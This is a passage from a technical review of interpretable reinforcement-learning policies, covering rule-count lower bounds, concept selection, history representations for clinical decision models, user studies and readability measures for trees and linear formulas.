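In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) turn the switches into a multi-step task. Each action flips two switches, and the agent earns a reward at every step when all of them are off. Flipping two switches never changes whether the number of switches on is odd or even, so the agent can earn a reward only if it starts with an even number on. Calculating the value of a state therefore requires working out whether that number is odd or even. Zhu and colleagues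 use a known theorem to show that this takes an enormous number of "and" and "or" operations if they are arranged in a fixed number of layers, as they are in decision sets, which have two.

The optimal policy is much easier to write down than the values. The agent only has to keep flipping two switches that are both on. For ten switches, this takes 45 rules, one for each pair, with two conditions each. When several rules match, any of them will do. If the number of switches that are on is odd, the agent can't earn anything, so every action is equally good. A problem with a complicated value function can therefore still have a simple optimal policy.

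Now suppose the agent can also leave at any time for a one-time reward of 50, while having all switches off is worth 100 as before. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy leaves immediately if an odd number of switches are on and starts flipping if the number is even. This policy again takes at least 512 rules. But the agent could instead flip pairs until at most one switch is on, and leave if one remains. This needs only the 45 rules for pairs, a rule to stay when all switches are off, and "leave" as the default. If all starting positions are equally likely, its average return is 73.3, compared with 73.8 for the optimal policy.

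The short policy loses so little because the agent's own actions reveal whether the count is odd, with a few steps' delay. This isn't possible when the agent has to decide immediately, as with the left and right turns. A sequential task can therefore have a nearly optimal short policy even when every exactly optimal one is long.

### Tasks that no simple input can fix

One extra input solves the problem with the switches, but other tasks have no such remedy. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) studies tasks that have a short description but a huge number of states. For example, "there are ten coins, and each action tosses one of them" describes a task completely, but writing out every transition probability would take more than ten million numbers. Liberatore proves that, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false, some of these tasks have no short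 optimal policy, not even one that nobody knows how to find. The size of every optimal policy for these tasks then grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the task's description.

Allender, Arora and colleagues, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, prove a related result that also rules out small policies that are only roughly optimal. Their tasks model an exchange in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has little time and asks random questions. The policy chooses the prover's answers, and the reward depends on whether the checker accepts. If small policies did well in all these tasks, small circuits could replace the prover and solve problems that most computer scientists believe are far too hard for them.

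Allender and colleagues' result covers practically every way of writing a policy, including rules, trees and neural networks. It also covers rules with extra inputs, as long as a small circuit can calculate those inputs. However, it applies to specially constructed tasks and describes what happens as they grow, so it doesn't show that a particular medical or engineering problem lacks a short policy.

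A readable policy can achieve the highest possible return, as five rules and a default do in the one-obstacle maze. But some tasks have no short optimal policy for a given set of inputs. The ten switches need 512 rules if the inputs are the switches themselves. For most practical tasks, there is no proof of whether a small policy can be optimal. Good results with small policies, such as Vos and Verwer's trees of depth 3, apply only to the tasks and inputs tested.

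## What counting rules leaves out: inputs, memory and human readers

The rules "if the number of switches turned on is odd, go left" and "if feature 13 is above 0.81, go left" are equally readable if readability is measured by counting rules. But a person can check the first by looking at the switches, and may have no idea what the second means. A short policy can also be hard to follow because the right action depends on earlier events, or because its conditions need arithmetic that people do slowly. Only tests with people can show how much each problem matters, and researchers have run few such tests on policies.

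### Rules about unnamed numbers

An agent that learns an Atari game from the screen usually receives four successive images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A rule about one pixel means little, because the ghost that covers it now will be somewhere else a moment later. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use a neural network to compress these images into 16 features, then fit simpler models to a trained agent's actions. One path through their decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man amounts to this rule:

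- If feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, take action 7.

The researchers had a language model explain the path. It wrote that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs, which only restates the rule. In Lipton's terms, the rule is simulatable but not decomposable, because nobody knows what the features measure. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to replace the features with ones that people can name.

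### Choosing concepts that matter

A concept-based policy starts from statements people understand, such as "the ball is moving left". One part of the system decides whether each statement is true, and another uses the answers to choose an action. People usually select these statements, called concepts, by hand. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a method that selects them automatically from a larger list.

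One example of the problem has four places in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and every action it takes in place 1 or 3 earns 1 point. The policy may use only one concept. The table shows the return from each place, calculated with γ = 0.9.

| Starting place | Unrestricted optimum | Concept: "the number is even" | Concept: "the number is divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
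| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.10 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.07 |

With the first concept, the agent moves if the number is even and stays if it is odd, which is optimal. With the second, places 1, 2 and 4 look the same and must share an action. Staying would trap an agent that starts in 2 or 4, so the best policy available is to keep moving until the agent reaches 3. An agent that starts in 1 therefore moves too, although it should stay. Both concepts are easy to understand, but the second lowers the average return by 0.43.

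The method measures how different two states s and s′ are by

$$D(s,s')=\max_a\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|$$

where Q is the return from taking action a and acting well afterwards. It then works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network policy and estimate Q.
2. Calculate D for pairs of states that the network visits.
3. Choose a fixed number of concepts so that the pairs that still look the same have the smallest total difference. At least 75% of the pairs in which the network takes different actions must look different.
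4. Train a new policy that receives only the chosen concepts.

If ε is the largest difference between any two states that look the same, a theorem from earlier work limits the loss of return to 2ε/(1 − γ)². This limit can be far too high to be useful. For the second concept in the ring, ε is 1.9, so the limit is 380, although no policy can earn a return above 10. Raman and colleagues also prove that a version of their method finds the lowest possible ε, but they dropped one of its constraints in the experiments because it was too strict in practice. The support for the method therefore comes from its experimental results rather than from these proofs.

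They tested it on cart-pole, Pong, Boxing, a grid where the agent needs a key to open a door, and simulated insulin dosing for diabetes. In each task, the method selected a quarter of the available concepts (3 of 12 in cart-pole and 57 of 228 in Pong). When the system always had correct information about which concepts were true, the method beat random choice and two simple selection rules in four of the five tasks. Its lead over the best alternative was 159% in cart-pole, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% on the grid and 5% in Boxing. On the grid, it usually selected concepts about the direction the agent was facing, which the two simple rules left out.

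These leads are over other choices of concepts, not over an unrestricted policy. The loss is clearest in cart-pole, where the maximum return is known and policies with two concepts reached at most 38% of it. The rule that Shahnazari and colleagues evolved needed only two conditions, on the pole's angle and angular velocity. But Raman and colleagues' list offered only two fixed thresholds for the angle and four for the angular velocity. Much of the loss may come from those thresholds, or from the selection and training, rather than from the limit of two concepts.

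### What the concepts hide

When the agent sees only images, a neural network has to detect each concept. Raman and colleagues' detectors were at least 95% accurate, except those for velocity in cart-pole, which were at least 85% accurate. Even 95% accuracy leads to frequent errors when a policy uses many concepts. If each of the 57 detectors in Pong were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 57 would be right at once on only about 5% of steps.

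A second neural network then chooses the action from the detectors' raw scores. In cart-pole, this network has two layers of 64 units and receives scores from three detectors. Two states with the same yes-or-no answers can lead to different actions because their raw scores differ, so a table of the eight possible combinations of answers could not exactly replace the network. A decision set that used the scores rounded to yes or no would make this second part readable, but the detectors would remain opaque.

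Named concepts still have a practical advantage, because people can check them against the image. If a detector labels the ball as moving left when it is moving right, a person can see the mistake without understanding the detector. Raman and colleagues simulated people correcting such mistakes. In cart-pole, correcting half of the concepts raised the return by 7%, and correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%. The simulated corrections were always right and came at every step. That would be hard for a person to match in a fast game, but it is more realistic for a weekly treatment decision.

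### When the present state is not enough

When an agent can't see the whole state, a memory of earlier observations can help. In Baugh and colleagues' corridor, an agent that sees only the walls needs nine steps on average without memory. An agent that remembers its previous view can follow two rules:

- If the previous view had a wall on the left, go left.
- Otherwise, go right.

This agent reaches the goal in three steps, as fast as one that knows its cell number.

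Medical decisions often depend on the past in the same way, since a doctor wants to know what a patient has already tried. In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict doctors' decisions for about 35,000 patients. The decisions were whether to order a brain scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease, which of eight types of therapy to give for rheumatoid arthritis, and which of 25 treatment options to use in intensive care for sepsis or for COPD, a lung disease.

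They compared several short summaries of each patient's record. In one of their examples, five visits by an arthritis patient become a few facts: the highest disease score was 10.5, and the patient has had cancer and has taken two of three types of drug. A rule can use such facts directly, though the summary loses the order of events. The table shows the AUC (50 for random guessing) of decision trees given different summaries and of a recurrent neural network given the whole record.

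| Information used | Alzheimer's scan | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present condition | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Previous treatment | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Both | 54.3 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Both, plus totals over all earlier visits | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Whole record (neural network) | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

Given the previous treatment and a few totals, the trees came within 3.4 points of the network on every task and slightly beat it on COPD. The network is now dated, and a newer one might do better, but the comparison between the summaries does not depend on the network.

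The previous treatment scored highly partly because doctors often continue it. It predicted decisions poorly early in sepsis care, when patients had not yet settled into a treatment, and did worse for patients whose condition was changing quickly. For arthritis, the researchers looked separately at visits where the doctor switched therapy, and a nearly optimal tree for those decisions needed about 30 leaves. They concede that people may struggle to understand a tree of that size as a whole.

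All these scores measure agreement with doctors, so a model can score well by copying their mistakes. The choice of summary also affects estimates of return from old records. One common method gives each patient's outcome a weight that grows whenever the model assigns a low probability to the doctor's action. With cruder summaries, the weights grew much faster from visit to visit, which makes the estimates less reliable.

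### Trees that carry their own memory

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) lets a decision tree learn its own summary of the patient's history. At each visit, the tree receives the patient's new measurements and the summary from the previous visit, which is a series of numbers. The leaf it reaches gives a probability for each action, a prediction of the next measurements and an updated summary for the next visit.

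As in Silva and colleagues' trees, the tests are soft during training, and the researchers simplify them afterwards. Training starts with one test and two leaves. The algorithm tries to split each leaf, keeps the split if it improves predictions on separate data, and finally removes branches that patients rarely reach.

The numbers carried forward are fixed at any one visit, so they shift the thresholds for the new measurements. A doctor could therefore see a different tree for each patient and visit, each based on familiar measurements, but not why the thresholds had moved, because the numbers that moved them have no names.

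One of Pace and colleagues' test problems shows this drawback. Its simulated doctor treats every patient who tested positive at any of the last three visits. With a hand-made summary that records whether any of those tests was positive, this policy takes one rule and a default of not treating. POETREE has to store the same fact in its unnamed numbers.

Pace and colleagues report that POETREE copied doctors' decisions more accurately than earlier methods. In Matsson and colleagues' comparison, it scored 62.8 for Alzheimer's scans, 90.0 for arthritis, 77.0 for sepsis and 81.9 for COPD. Ordinary trees that took the previous treatment and totals as inputs did better on all four tasks. On sepsis, POETREE scored slightly below even a tree given no history. Matsson and colleagues tried only five settings for each model, so more careful tuning might have helped POETREE. Still, simple summaries of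 the past are a strong alternative and are easier to read.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) builds new policies from readable models of doctors' decisions. A new policy may choose only among the treatments that doctors most often give to patients in the same state, so old records contain enough similar cases to estimate how well it would work. Matsson considers the results for arthritis and sepsis promising. However, the restriction rules out treatments that doctors seldom use, even if those treatments would work better.

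### A test with fifteen readers

The 2016 study with Stanford students tested whether people understood rules for diagnosis. Silva and colleagues ran a similar test for policies, using an online questionnaire with 15 people. Each participant received a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network, all for cart-pole. The researchers simplified the network's weights so that people could calculate its output by hand. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated how understandable and useful the policy was.

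| Compared with the simplified network | Decision tree | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Higher (t = 6.02) | Higher (t = 4.24) |
| Time for the five states | Shorter (z = −4.07) | Shorter (z = −5.23) |

The further these statistics are from zero, the less likely chance is to explain the difference. All four differences are statistically significant. The tree had the clearer lead in ratings and the list had the clearer lead in time, but the paper reports no direct test of the tree against the list. When the participants later saw the full network, they said they would have given up on it.

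The paper reports ratings and times but not how many answers were correct, so we don't know whether people used the tree or the list accurately. Participants also worked only on single decisions. They didn't have to predict what the cart would do over the next ten steps, find a faulty rule or describe the policy as a whole. The study did not include a decision set.

The readers' preferences also don't measure performance. Readers found the hard list quick to use, but this type of list earned less reward in cart-pole than the hard tree.

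### Measuring readability without people

Tests with people are expensive, and a study of one policy says little about thousands of others. The 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues avoids this by measuring the running time and size of each policy's code, written out in plain Python. For example, one policy for Mountain Car calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
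- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy then takes the action with the highest score. Without the rewriting, standard software hides the calculations inside shared routines, so policies of very different sizes get almost the same measurements.

Kohler and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks, including control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. All the policies imitated expert networks, so poor results may come from the imitation rather than from their form.

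More readable policies did not always earn lower returns. In Lunar Lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without earning less. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game, possibly because the more complicated ones had copied chance details of the expert's play. In Seaquest, where the agent receives 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen, none of the policies reached the target score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be.

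A small network came out best in Lunar Lander and a tree came out best in Pong, probably because the two tasks require different kinds of decisions. A network can weigh tilt against speed in one calculation, while a tree needs many thresholds to approximate the same decision boundary. The tree is simpler when a few thresholds on single inputs are enough.

The time measure agrees with the user studies that favour trees over equations, but both measures miss several things that matter to readers:

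- **Meaning.** A test of feature 13 takes a computer as long as a test of speed. Replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" even makes the program larger, though it becomes easier to read.
- **Mental arithmetic.** A computer multiplies 30.830 by a velocity almost as quickly as it compares two numbers. A person doesn't.
- **Simpler equivalents.** Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the Mountain Car policy pushes right if the velocity is above about −0.009 and left if it is below. It does nothing only when the car is rolling right at almost top speed. This is nearly the rule that Shahnazari and colleagues' list reduced to, "push the way the car is already moving", but a reader is unlikely to see that in nine coefficients.

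### How far a tree can shrink

Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their measure of readability and test how many leaves they can remove. They train trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural networks, then cut the trees down with three methods. The most successful one on most tasks works like this:

1. Run the policy and count how often it uses each part of the tree.
2. Remove a batch of the least-used parts.
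3. Run the smaller tree. If the return has fallen too far, restore the batch, split it in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, and repeat until nothing more can go.

Step 3 is necessary because a rarely used branch may be the one that prevents a crash. The table shows some of the trees for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power.

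| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

Cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 removed 97% of its leaves but lowered its return by only 13%, and the smaller tree still passed the usual success threshold of 200. The 32-leaf tree also did better than the 126-leaf tree, perhaps because some of the removed branches were harmful. Chance may also have contributed, since the standard deviations for these trees range from 91 to 164 points.

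Pruning can't make up for a poor starting tree. For two walking robots, Half Cheetah and Walker2d, even the trees with up to 1,024 leaves reached only 56% and 46% of the networks' return. Pruning may also miss the smallest good tree, because it only removes parts of an existing one. In cart-pole, it cut a tree from eight leaves to six without loss, but Bastani and colleagues had already reached the maximum score with two leaves. Ringer and Tokic themselves doubt that counting leaves is enough, because people may find a larger tree with clear inputs easier to read than a smaller one without them.

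### Can anyone read a long formula?

Linear formulas avoid the problem of too many leaves. For cart-pole, Qian and colleagues reduce a policy to one formula with four terms: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four have positive weights, so the formula favours pushing right more strongly as the cart and pole move or lean further right. A reader can see this without calculating anything.

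The same approach breaks down when there are more than two actions. For Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues number the actions 0 (do nothing), 1 (left engine), 2 (main engine) and 3 (right engine). One of their formulas is

$$f=1.81-0.0252x-0.575y-0.676v_x-2.69v_y+1.12\theta+4.57\omega-0.536c_L-1.12c_R$$

Here x and y give the position, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocity, θ the angle and ω the angular velocity, while $c_L$ and $c_R$ show whether each leg touches the ground. The policy rounds f to the nearest action number. Every input has a clear meaning, and a person could do the eight multiplications in a few minutes. But the actions are numbered in an arbitrary order, so a value midway between "left engine" and "right engine" selects the main engine. In the formula, falling faster moves the decision from the main engine towards the right engine, which makes no physical sense.

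A separate formula for each action avoids this problem. The table shows each model's return as a percentage of the return of the network it copied. A2C, like PPO and DQN, is a training algorithm.

| Network | Decision tree | One formula, rounded | One formula per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | −258.1% | 99.1% |
| DQN | 45.6% | −1,471.0% | 198.4% |
| A2C | 55.0% | −598.8% | 44.9% |

With one formula per action, a reader needs 32 multiplications for each decision in Lunar Lander and 48 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the PPO agent uses four actions. People can repeat such a long calculation but can hardly understand the formulas behind it. The weights are hard to interpret separately because a positive weight on speed in one formula does not favour that action if another formula gives speed a larger weight. In Ms. Pac-Man, the inputs are the 16 unnamed features, so even comparing the formulas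 would not explain the agent's behaviour.

Trees did better in Ms. Pac-Man and almost matched the returns of the PPO and DQN networks. Qian and colleagues cut one of these trees to three levels to keep it legible in print, then asked 50 people to work out its action in four situations and rate how much they trusted it. The reported return, however, came from the full tree. The questions are also hard to match to the printed tree. They list values as high as 24,553 for features 2, 4 and 12, while the paper's worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. The participants' answers therefore can't show whether people can follow the policy that played the game.
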